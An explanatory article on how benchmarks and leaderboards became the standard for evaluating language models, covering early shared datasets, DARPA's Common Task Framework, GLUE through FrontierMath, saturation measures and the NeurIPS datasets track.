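# How benchmarks and leaderboards became the standard way to evaluate large language models

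## Shared tests in AI research before large language models

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a large body of writing, adjusting the numbers inside it until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, can also answer questions, translate and write code, because a user can phrase each of these tasks as text to continue. This range of abilities makes the models hard to compare. Researchers and companies mostly compare them by giving them the same questions and counting the right answers.

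A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which a research community uses to compare systems. Each question or task is called an item. For example, an item might ask which gas plants take from the air for photosynthesis, and offer (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) carbon dioxide and (D) argon. A model gets one point for answering C and none for any other answer. Its score is the share of points it gets, so 800 right answers on 1,000 items make 80%. Blind guessing on four-option items like this one would score about 25%. Real benchmarks can be much longer. MMLU, a multiple-choice test that technology executives have quoted to shareholders, has 14,042 questions, as Moritz Hardt notes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, so a single answer changes the score by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

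The items that count towards the score form the test set, and the model should not have seen them in training. A program that had merely stored the answer key would score 100% and be useless on any other question. What people want to know is how the model would do on new items of the same kind, and the score is an estimate of that. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the estimate out as follows. A model f answers n items x₁ to xₙ, whose correct answers are y₁ to yₙ. A function ℓ charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The error rate is then

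(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

which is a plain average. It comes close to the error rate on unseen items if the model is independent of the test items, if the items are independent random draws from one population, and if there are enough of them. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of n, as Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, explain, so halving it takes four times as many items. Whether the items stand for the ability named in the benchmark's title is a separate matter, which psychologists call construct validity.

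A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score or by votes. The state of the art is the best score anyone has reported on a benchmark. Both "state of the art" and "benchmark" predate computing. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, finds "the present state of the art" in eighteenth-century writing on technical subjects such as navigation. The word "benchmark" referred to a mark that surveyors carved into a stable structure to record its height above sea level. By the 1960s, computer buyers were asking for standard benchmark problems so that they could compare how long rival machines took to do the same job before buying one. The researchers who built the first shared test in machine learning had a different problem, which was that they could not tell which published results to believe.

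### Highleyman's characters

In the late 1950s, several American laboratories were trying to get computers to read hand-printed letters and digits. Each tested its method on its own samples, and nobody else had checked the results, so high accuracy could have come from either a good method or tidy handwriting.

In 1959, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky built a scanner at Bell Labs that reduced each handwritten character to a 12-by-12 grid of black or white cells and stored it on punch cards. They had 50 people write out the 26 capital letters and the ten digits, which gave them 1,800 characters, and then tested other researchers' methods on this data. Woody Bledsoe and his colleague Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy on hand-printed characters, but when Highleyman and Kamentsky duplicated the method on their own data, they got 19.6% (Orr and Kang, 2024, *AI as a Sport*). Random guessing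 among 36 characters would score just under 3%.

Bledsoe thought the new figure too low and asked for the data. Highleyman mailed the cards to Sandia Labs, where Bledsoe trained the method on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other ten. This may be the first time anyone divided a dataset into a training part and a test part. Bledsoe divided it by writer because a random split would have trained the machine on handwriting from the same people it was tested on. Highleyman soon worked out the theory of such tests, and in *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962) he treated designing a machine and testing it as "two distinct and consecutive processes".

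With some tuning Bledsoe got the error down to about 60%, or roughly 40% correct, which was twice what the Bell Labs pair had found and half of what he had first published. He blamed the data, and suggested that good performance might take 1,000 alphabets where Highleyman had 50. Other groups then tried the same cards. Hardt and Recht have collected their results:

| Who tried it | Method | Error on all 36 characters |
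|---|---|---|
| Highleyman and Kamentsky, Bell Labs | Bledsoe and Browning's, duplicated | 80.4% |
| Bledsoe, Sandia Labs | his own, tuned | about 60% |
| Chow, Burroughs Corporation | statistical decision theory | 41.7% |
| Munson, Duda and Hart, Stanford Research Institute | copy the label of the most similar known character | 47.5% |
| Munson, Duda and Hart | edge detectors and a trained classifier | 31.7% |
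| Human readers, informal trial | | 15.7% |

The last row supports part of Bledsoe's complaint. People misread almost one character in six, so the scans had lost information that no method could recover, and the Stanford group concluded that the grid needed at least 20 by 20 cells. The test was also small, with 360 characters from ten writers. At an error rate of 40%, the standard error would be about 2.6 percentage points if the characters were independent, and it is larger because characters written by the same person resemble each other. Chow's lead over Bledsoe, who used the same split, is too wide to be luck, but a lead of two or three points would have meant little.

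In 1963 Highleyman offered copies of his data cards to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage. He called them an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard", and wrote that a proper standard ought to be "well thought out and certainly more complete than this data of mine". Researchers used the data anyway, because it was available and they would otherwise have had to keep taking each other's word for their results.

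Orr and Kang see this episode as a research community forming around a dataset, though the community was tiny. Hardt and Recht estimate that fewer than twenty copies of the dataset may have been distributed, and they find that hardly anyone remembered it by the late 1980s. Money brought shared tests back at that time, on a much larger scale.

### The Common Task Framework

During the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, gave American AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. The laboratories promised a great deal. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two of the best-known figures in the field, assigned a group of students to build "a significant portion of a visual system" over one summer. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, published a letter accusing speech recognition researchers of behaving like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers".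 Funding collapsed in the 1970s. Officials who might have wanted to restart it could not tell progress from salesmanship, because nearly everything they knew about a system came from the people who had built it.

Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, found a way round this in 1986. His speech recognition programme defined a task in detail and fixed a numerical measure of success. All participating laboratories worked on the same data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, scored the results as a neutral party. Participants later named the arrangement the Common Task Framework.

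One of its first products was TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech named after Texas Instruments and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It holds about five hours of recordings of 630 people reading ten sentences each. A prototype came out on CD-ROM in December 1988, already divided into training and test parts. Most of the readers worked for Texas Instruments, and 578 of the 630 were white. Given such data, Hardt and Recht find it unsurprising that early speech recognisers had marked racial and demographic biases.

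Speech researchers at first counted the percentage of words that a system got right, and later settled on the word error rate, which Ruder, in *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, gives as

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the correct transcript.

The TIMIT sentence "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" has eleven words. If a recogniser returns "She had a dark suit in greasy wash all year", it has substituted one word and dropped another, so its error rate is 2/11, or about 18%. The measure treats every word as equally important, so dropping "not" counts the same as dropping "the". But it reflects the work of correcting a transcript, and two people who apply it to the same output will get the same number.

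That last property mattered most in Washington, because an official who knew nothing about acoustics could plot the error rate year by year and show the curve to whoever controlled the budget. Kenneth Church, a language researcher who lived through the period, called the programme "glamour-and-deceit-proof", borrowing two of Pierce's insults. Church and Hestness (2019) argue in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other sort of programme could have been funded in America at the time.

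Hardly anyone liked shared tests at first. Sceptics in other government agencies objected that "You can not turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure". This was a fair point, since measurement can show progress on a problem but can't make an impossible problem solvable. Researchers disliked the loss of freedom. One complaint was that it was like being back in first grade, where you are told exactly what to do and then tested again and again.

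Researchers who had protested at two official tests a year later began testing their own systems every hour on data they had set aside, and some laboratories joined the evaluations without any DARPA money. In a talk that Campolo quotes, Mark Liberman, a linguist who has written much of the history of the framework, compares the cycle of training and testing to gambling and calls it addictive. Researchers who might once have waited months to find out whether an idea worked could now find out the same afternoon. They could also see small gains, keep them and build on them.

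Many in the field credit Wayne with the later progress in speech recognition, but how much the framework contributed is harder to establish. The story comes largely from participants such as Church and Liberman, and nobody ran a comparable programme without the tests. There is firmer evidence that research habits changed. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in language-processing papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later. In 1992, NIST and DARPA extended the approach to document search with the Text Retrieval Conference, a yearly round of common tasks. Search researchers already accepted the approach, having shared test collections since the 1960s.

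### From public data to public contests

Some of the sharing began with researchers rather than government. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to compare his algorithms with a rival family of methods, and thought it ridiculous that the field had no common store of data. He put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download, and it became the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Within a decade, critics were blaming it for many dull papers reporting small improvements.

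An early leaderboard also appeared in the 1990s. MNIST is a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits drawn from NIST data, with 10,000 reserved for testing. Yann LeCun, one of its creators, kept a list of results on his personal website. In February 1999, the error rates on the list ranged from 12.0% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for the best neural network. The second-best system had an error rate of 0.8%, a difference of about ten images. But the list was a reference table that LeCun updated by hand, and there was no prize for first place.

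In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered a $1 million prize to whoever could beat the accuracy of its recommendation software, Cinematch, by 10%. Cinematch recommended films based on the one-to-five-star ratings customers had given to earlier rentals, and Netflix's engineers had stopped making headway with it. The company published 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers. It scored entries by the root-mean-square error of their predicted ratings, which squares each error before averaging, so an error of two stars counts four times as much as an error of one.

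The data may have attracted outsiders as much as the money did, since hardly anyone beyond the big companies had ever worked with so much of it. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part. Netflix scored their entries on two test sets and kept one private so that a team could not win by tuning its system to the results it got back. A public leaderboard showed each team's score, the time of its entry and how far it was from the 10% mark. According to Orr and Kang, topping the leaderboard soon became an aim in itself, and participants kept refreshing the page in the last hours of the contest.

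BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a team led by researchers at AT&T, reached the target accuracy on June 26, 2009 and won the million dollars. Netflix never put the winning system into service. It used a neural network to combine the outputs of 104 algorithms from several groups, and two Netflix engineers later explained that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". Netflix had also begun streaming films in 2007 and could now see what people started, paused, finished and watched next. Predicting star ratings had become much less useful than predicting what would keep a customer watching.

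The contest failed even though the 10% improvement was real and the private test set had kept the measurement reliable. The scoring rule did not include the cost of running a system, so the teams reasonably ignored it. The rule had also been fixed in 2006, and by 2009 the company had a different problem to solve.

### ImageNet

Language-model developers look back to the ImageNet challenge more often than to any other contest. It ran every year from 2010 to 2017, and entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Some 49,000 online workers had labelled the underlying collection. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton beat every other entry by a wide margin, and much of the field turned to neural networks as a result. Researchers later built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure and ran the old models on it. All of the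 models were less accurate, some substantially, but those that had done better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones too. Hardt concludes in the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that such a benchmark ranks models reliably, but that their accuracy scores do not carry over even to a very similar set of pictures.

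## How a set of test questions becomes a standard for language models

In early 2018, language researchers had no equivalent of ImageNet, the test that nearly all vision researchers used. Some worked on translation and others on deciding whether a film review was favourable, and a system's good score on one task was a poor predictor of its score on another. That April, a team from New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). It averaged a system's scores on nine existing tasks into one number and had a public leaderboard.

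Over the following year, GLUE set the pattern for later tests. In October 2018 Google researchers published BERT, a language model that scored 80.5% on GLUE, 7.7 points above the previous best. Anyone with a rival method now had to run GLUE to compare it with BERT, and a reviewer could ask for the score if a paper left it out. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) calls good benchmark results a form of "scientific capital", which researchers seek and use to rank each other's work.

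Models passed the human score on GLUE within about a year of its release. Ruder notes that this took more than 15 years on MNIST and on Switchboard, a test of recognising telephone speech. GLUE was close to saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. The models still trailed people on some of the nine tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and were far from answering questions in general, so nobody took their scores to mean that computers now understood language. In 2019 the GLUE team released SuperGLUE, which kept the leaderboard and the single average but used eight mostly harder tasks. By 2021 models had passed the human score on that as well.

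### Broader tests, then harder ones

The table below follows the main sequence from there. The September 2026 scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that model.

| Benchmark | Released | Size | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 2018 | 9 tasks | 80.5% (BERT) | above human level within about a year |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | 8 tasks | 71.5% (a BERT system) | above human level by 2021 |
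| MMLU | 2020 | 14,042 questions | 43.9% (GPT-3) | above 90% by the end of 2024 |
| BIG-bench | 2022 | 204 tasks | all models well below people | nearly perfect by early 2025 |
| GPQA | 2023 | 448 questions, 198 in the "Diamond" subset | 39% (GPT-4) | 96.0% on Diamond (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | 2,500 questions | under 10% | 65.0% with tools (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) |
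| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 2025 | 48 unpublished problems, later 41 | 6.3% (o4-mini) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Systems could prepare for GLUE by training on labelled examples of each task. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues removed that step in MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) to measure what a model had already learned from general text. The test gives a model at most five worked examples, then multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, some at school level and some from professional exams. Students collected the questions from free online sources. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* reports that crowd workers without special training got 34.5% right and that the creators estimated experts would get 89.8%. The creators expected the test to be "an enduring and informative goalpost". It lasted longer than GLUE, but GPT-4 had already reached 86.4% in March 2023.

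MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU. Its builders ran eight models on the MMLU questions and removed the 5,886 that most of the models got right. They then added difficult questions from other collections and raised the number of options from four to ten, so blind guessing scores 10% instead of 25%. The final test has about 12,000 questions.

BIG-bench had many more kinds of task. Anyone could propose one on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 405 authors contributed to the final 204. Because the tasks used different scoring rules, each one needed a low and a high reference score, so that the organisers could put every result on a common scale:

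100 × (score − low) / (high − low)

If a task's low reference is 25%, the rate for guessing, and its high reference is 100%, a raw score of 62.5% becomes a normalized score of 50. Within a year, models had passed the average human rater on most of the tasks. Researchers then picked 23 tasks on which models had still trailed people and called them BIG-Bench Hard. By early 2025, models got nearly everything right on those too, and a third version, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, replaced each task with a harder one of the same type.

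In 2022, a Stanford group released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) to address the problem that developers were choosing their own tests, so their results hardly overlapped. Before HELM, the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of the scenarios the group considered essential. The group raised that figure to 96% by running 30 models under the same conditions. Besides accuracy, it measured things such as whether a model's confidence matched its success rate, whether spelling mistakes made its answers worse, and how often it produced abusive text.

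By 2023 the leading models could answer most ordinary exam questions, so test builders turned to specialists. For GPQA, 61 people who had doctorates or were working towards them wrote new questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Two other experts in the same field checked each question, and three skilled people from other fields tried to answer it with full use of the web. The experts got 65% and the outsiders 34%, although the outsiders spent more than half an hour on a typical question. The Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions on which both checking experts agreed with the answer and at most one outsider got it right. GPQA was designed for experiments on how people can supervise an AI system whose answers they can't check, but companies mostly use it as a science exam.

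Humanity's Last Exam, by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, extended the method to about a hundred subjects, though 41% of its questions are mathematics. Its organisers tried each proposed question on leading models and kept those the models failed. The launch scores are therefore less dramatic than they look, because those models would score badly on questions selected this way whatever the subject. Any new model with different weaknesses would also have produced some of the later rise. The model that scored 65.0% in the table also had tools, which the models at launch did not have.

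### Few tests become standards

Unlike MMLU, many benchmarks are hardly used. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) analyzed 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website that collected results from machine-learning papers. Only 1,935 (51%) had results from three or more dates, and the rest had barely been used after their release. The true share of barely used benchmarks is probably lower, because the team estimated that the website had only about a third of the record-setting results in the literature. Use of the other benchmarks was very uneven. Of the language datasets that first appeared on the site in 2018, the top 22% accounted for as many papers as the remaining 78%.

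Ott and colleagues also compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Seven of the popular datasets and none of the unpopular ones had their own leaderboard. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author at a top university or company, compared with a fifth of the unpopular ones. Popular datasets also tended to contain several tests, as GLUE does. Launching a dataset through a competition made no difference. With 40 datasets and no experiment, the comparison can't show whether leaderboards attract users or whether people who build good datasets also tend to set up leaderboards.

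Koch and colleagues had used the same website to find out whether research was becoming more concentrated. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers in 133 task communities, meaning groups of researchers working on the same problem, such as sentiment analysis. For each community they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If researchers use dataset i a total of xᵢ times, and there are n datasets with average use x̄, then

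G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄),

with a correction of n/(n − 1) for small samples. A value of 0 means that researchers use all datasets equally, and 1 means that they use only one. Five datasets with 60, 16, 12, 8 and 4 uses have a Gini of 0.60, which was the median for a community in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of the communities, the team found a rise of 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.

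The rise was smaller in language research, and in some versions of the statistical model the trend there reversed. So the study is better evidence that use was concentrated than that it was becoming more concentrated among language researchers. The study also left out datasets used only by their creators, so the imbalance was probably greater than it appears.

It also found that in most communities, the majority of papers used datasets built for a different task, even though most communities had created more datasets than they imported. The most popular datasets came from a few elite institutions. A team that wants attention for a new method has good reason to use a test its readers already know, even if another would suit the problem better.

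Company announcements have largely replaced reviewed papers as the place where developers report what their models can do. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most common, a set of competition problems for American high-school students called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

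Even the most successful tests are missing from many model announcements. A buyer who wants to compare two models from different companies may find only a few tests that both companies report. HELM's builders set out to fix much the same problem in 2022. Unlike academics, companies also have a reason to leave out a test on which a competitor does better. They can also write their own tests. Of the 231 benchmarks, 36 came wholly or partly from a developer that then used them on its own models.

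### Why an established test is hard to displace

A new benchmark has no earlier scores for comparison. Readers in 2022 could interpret a score of 70% on MMLU because they knew GPT-3's score. To allow the same comparison on a new test, someone has to run older models on it, which costs money and becomes impossible once a company has withdrawn them. Researchers also do not have to justify using the old test, because everyone uses it. If they replace it, they have to persuade reviewers that the replacement is sound and that they did not choose it to make their results look better.

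Developers may keep using a benchmark after faults are found in it. In July 2025 the research laboratory FutureHouse published a review in which about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the test's appearances in 2025 announcements came after that review. The criticism clearly did not stop developers from using the test, but the figure can't show whether it discouraged some of them. The test was only six months old in July and nearly half the year remained, so many of its appearances would have come after the review anyway.

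Government regulation may also keep tests in use. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists several provisions of the European Union's AI Act that rely on benchmarks, including those for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. An official who has classified models with one test will have to justify switching to another.

Old tests fall out of use unevenly. In the 2025 announcements, MMLU was still the tenth most popular benchmark overall, five years after its release. It ranked 35th for closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, and first for the ten fully open-source models. This is probably because a company with one of the strongest models gains nothing by showing that it scores 92% like its competitors, while people building smaller models still have room to improve on MMLU and many earlier results to compare with.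 OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra don't include MMLU.

### How to tell when a test is saturated

GPQA Diamond does have a row in those tables, and the six models in it score between 92.6% and 96.0%. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose a way to decide whether such a test can still separate the best models. They take the highest score, s₁, and the fifth highest, s₅, and divide the gap by its standard error:

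R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

The saturation index is exp(−R²). It is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and falls towards 0 as the models spread out. A benchmark counts as highly saturated from 0.7 upwards. The value of m is the square root of the number of questions, not the number itself, because the benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and the largest could otherwise look unsaturated merely because of their size.

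On GPQA Diamond, the top five scores in OpenAI's table range from 93.7% to 96.0%, a gap of 2.3 points, or four or five questions. If the formula uses the square root of the number of questions, about 14, the standard error is 8.3 points and the index is 0.93, so the test counts as very highly saturated. If it uses all 198 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points and the index drops to 0.34, so the test counts as moderately saturated. Even then, the gap is only about one standard error, too small to establish which model is better.

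The choice of m matters as much for the study's main result, that 29 of 60 language benchmarks are highly saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues set m to the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands, but their order from least to most saturated hardly changed. The index is therefore useful for comparing benchmarks, but the finding that nearly half are highly saturated depends on the value chosen for m.

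The study is best known for finding that a secret test set does not keep a benchmark from saturating, but it compared only four private benchmarks with 56 public ones, too few to settle the matter. Larger tests were less saturated, though this partly follows from the formula, in which more questions mean less noise. As expected, saturation was more common among benchmarks over five years old (54.5%) than among those under two (a striking 42.9%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

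### FrontierMath Tier 4

The non-profit research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath with money from OpenAI. Mathematicians wrote hundreds of new problems for it, and nearly all of them were kept unpublished. When the first problems came out in November 2024, every model solved less than 2% (Digital Applied, 2026). In July 2025, Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that can take specialists days or weeks, with two used as public examples and 48 for scoring. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best result that month, solving three problems, or 6.3% (Wolf, 2025), while most leading models solved none.

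GPT-5 Pro later solved six Tier 4 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in early 2026. Around that time the best score on the easier tiers was 50%, and its creators expected the test to saturate within a year or two, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. Tier 4 saturated sooner, in September, when GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of its 41 problems (97.6%).

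The test had 41 problems by then because it had changed. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* shows that Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven in June 2026. Before that, models may have received no credit for right answers to faulty problems, so part of the rise probably came from repairing the test. The conditions had also become easier. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as much text to work with on each problem. Neither change comes close to explaining the rise from three solved problems to 40. Even on the old version, the number solved had gone from three to 18 in well under a year.

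Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May 2026. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), he explains that most of these tests had used plain-text questions with easily graded answers, and problems that an expert could solve in a few hours but a model couldn't. A new test now has to give up at least one of these features. Epoch staff tried using pictures. They laid out the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models to find the step in the manual where each part first appears. The best models got about 40%, and the staff estimated that a person could do the task in under half an hour.

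Another solution is to ask questions that no human has answered. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed and that were still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose ones that seemed important and hard. A model has to write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it gets one attempt at each problem with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and four other models solved none.

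The format partly explains the low score. A model might find a proof but run out of money before translating it into Lean. When Epoch allowed GPT-6 Astra more attempts and larger budgets, it solved three more problems, at a total cost of over $220,000. The number of usable problems will also fall as solutions are published, because later models may be trained on them. To account for this, Epoch compares models only on the problems that were still open when their training data ended.

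## What conferences and survey articles reward

Writing a test such as GPQA or FrontierMath takes experts months. The researchers who organise the work usually want a publication from it, because universities and laboratories hire largely on the basis of papers. In machine learning, the papers that count most appear at a few large annual conferences, which reject about three-quarters of submissions. Until recently, reviewers at these conferences mainly wanted new methods. Researchers needed benchmark results to show that a method worked, but they gained little from building the benchmark.

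### A conference track for datasets and tests

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the largest of these meetings. Vanschoren and Yeung (2021), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, estimated that it had been accepting fewer than five papers a year that proposed new datasets, and about ten that systematically compared algorithms on many datasets. They attributed this to incentives, because a record score on one of a few popular datasets helped a paper get accepted, while work on less familiar real-world data was harder to publish. The reviewing rules also suited papers about algorithms better than papers about datasets. Reviewers normally do not know who wrote a paper, but a dataset on a public website often reveals who made it. Reviewers also need to check things about a dataset that do not apply to an algorithm, such as how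 it was collected and whether it will stay available.

The new track's rules let reviewers see the authors' names and required authors to explain how they had gathered their data, how others should use it and who would maintain it. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021) reports that the track accepted 174 of 484 submissions (36%) in its first year. The second year was similar, with 163 of 447 accepted (NeurIPS, 2022), but the numbers rose sharply after that.

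| Year | Submissions | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | |
| 2022 | 447 | −8% |
| 2023 | 987 | +121% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | +84% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | +10% |

The last three counts come from NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), which describes "three years of exponential growth". Submissions fell in 2022 and doubled only once, in 2023, although NeurIPS wrote in a later post that they doubled every year through 2024. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 deadlines and probably contributed more to the jump than the track's rules, since the rules had already been in place for two years. NeurIPS as a whole was also growing.

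The track also became harder to get into. In 2024 it accepted 25.3% of submissions, compared with 25.8% for the main programme. That was still about 460 papers, whereas NeurIPS had once accepted perhaps 15 of this kind a year. Some of the 460 would have been accepted elsewhere without the track, but researchers who build tests can now publish at a top conference without inventing a method.

Dataset papers are hard to judge. The track's chairs noticed that a dataset is rarely "technically incorrect" in the way a proof or an algorithm can be, so reviewers' scores cluster near the top. It is also a matter of taste whether a dataset for a neglected problem is worth more than another one for a famous problem. In 2025 the chairs therefore had senior reviewers rank the papers in their batch and defend in writing any paper that scored below the track's average of 4.25. They also required authors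 to put their data on a lasting public site with a machine-readable description. In a survey afterwards, 11% of reviewers said they had judged the papers without looking at the datasets directly. Only 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers answered, and careless reviewers were perhaps the least likely to reply.

The track mostly rewarded new material. NeurIPS found that 84% of the papers the track accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation. The track had welcomed audits of existing datasets from the start, but evidently few were written or few were accepted.

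For 2026 the organisers renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets. NeurIPS (2026) explains that benchmarks are only one form of evaluation, alongside others such as user studies and red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. A paper may now consist entirely of a critique, a failed replication or a comparison of two ways of running the same test, and it need not "beat a baseline". Authors who release data must say which claims it can support and under what assumptions. The NeurIPS (2026) call for papers also made anonymous submission the default, with an exception for datasets that would reveal who made them. Anonymity was one of the main obstacles the founders had removed in 2021, but it makes more sense now that many papers in the track may contain no new data.

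Critics of benchmarks already had another outlet in the position paper tracks at NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which publish papers that argue for a view. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) classed 19 of 95 papers at NeurIPS and 25 of 96 at ICML as critiques of existing benchmarks. Together these were 23% of the papers, a larger share than any other type except studies that measure something.

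### Counting benchmark papers

Other conferences show the same growth. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found that the share of benchmark papers in a sample of conference papers rose between 2020 and 2025, and faster after 2022.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, gives a closer count for language models. The reviewers searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for titles and abstracts that contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". They found 2,189 matches, only 14 of them from 2018 and 2019. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to remove 1,251 papers, more than half, that did not create a benchmark. Many of these proposed a new technique and reported that it had raised scores on existing tests. After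 further sifting, 29 experts read the remaining 522 papers and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. The number of such papers rose every year up to 2024, the last year the search covered.

The search exaggerates the rise somewhat. For 2018 and 2019 it covered only three of the six conferences, because the other three had too few abstracts available. Also, hardly anyone wrote "LLM" in 2018, so a paper from that year could describe a benchmark for the same sort of system and not match. But the search left out tests that companies published on their own and everything in specialist journals. Those gaps matter more for later years, when companies were writing many of their own tests.

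Academics wrote about half of the 445 papers without any co-author from industry. That fits their budgets, since a university group can't afford to train a frontier model but can afford to write questions for one and pay for the answers. It can also save money by taking questions from an earlier benchmark, as 42.6% of the benchmarks did for at least some items, or by having a language model write them, as 31.2% did for some. Reviewers can then judge a paper on its topic and its table of results without learning much about whether the test is any good. Most of the Oxford-led review is about this problem.

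### What surveys do

Researchers need survey articles to keep track of the hundreds of new tests published each year. A survey article reviews the literature on a subject and arranges it under headings. The best-known survey of this field is *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* by Chang and colleagues, which first appeared in July 2023. It classifies evaluations by "what", "where" and "how". "What" is the ability or use being tested, such as reasoning, robustness, medicine or social science. "Where" is the benchmark, which may be general or specific to one area. "How" is the scoring method, either automatic or human. A set of medical exam questions with an answer key would therefore go under medical applications, specific benchmarks and automatic evaluation.

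Three months later, *Evaluating Large Language Models* (Guo et al., 2023) divided the field by purpose into knowledge and capability, alignment, and safety, with separate chapters for specialised fields such as law and finance. It defined alignment as whether a model behaves in line with human values, and included truthfulness. Chang and colleagues had discussed factual accuracy among the language tasks, next to reasoning and translation. So the same test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods could count as a test of skill in one survey and a test of values in the other. A developer who wants to show progress on safety or alignment has some freedom to choose the classification that suits.

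By 2025 there were so many benchmarks that they had become a subject for surveys themselves. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni et al., 2025) sorted 283 of them into general abilities, subject areas such as engineering, and particular targets such as risk, reliability and agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps). It also gave more space to the benchmarks' faults, including scores inflated by contamination and questions that favoured some languages and cultures. It criticised how few benchmarks checked the way a model reached its answer or tested it in an environment that changed as it acted.

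People have good reason to write surveys, which need no experiments and attract citations from researchers who want to introduce the subject in a sentence and would rather cite one article than many. Even Eriksson and colleagues, whose own review lists criticisms of benchmarks, cite the survey by Chang and colleagues more than once.

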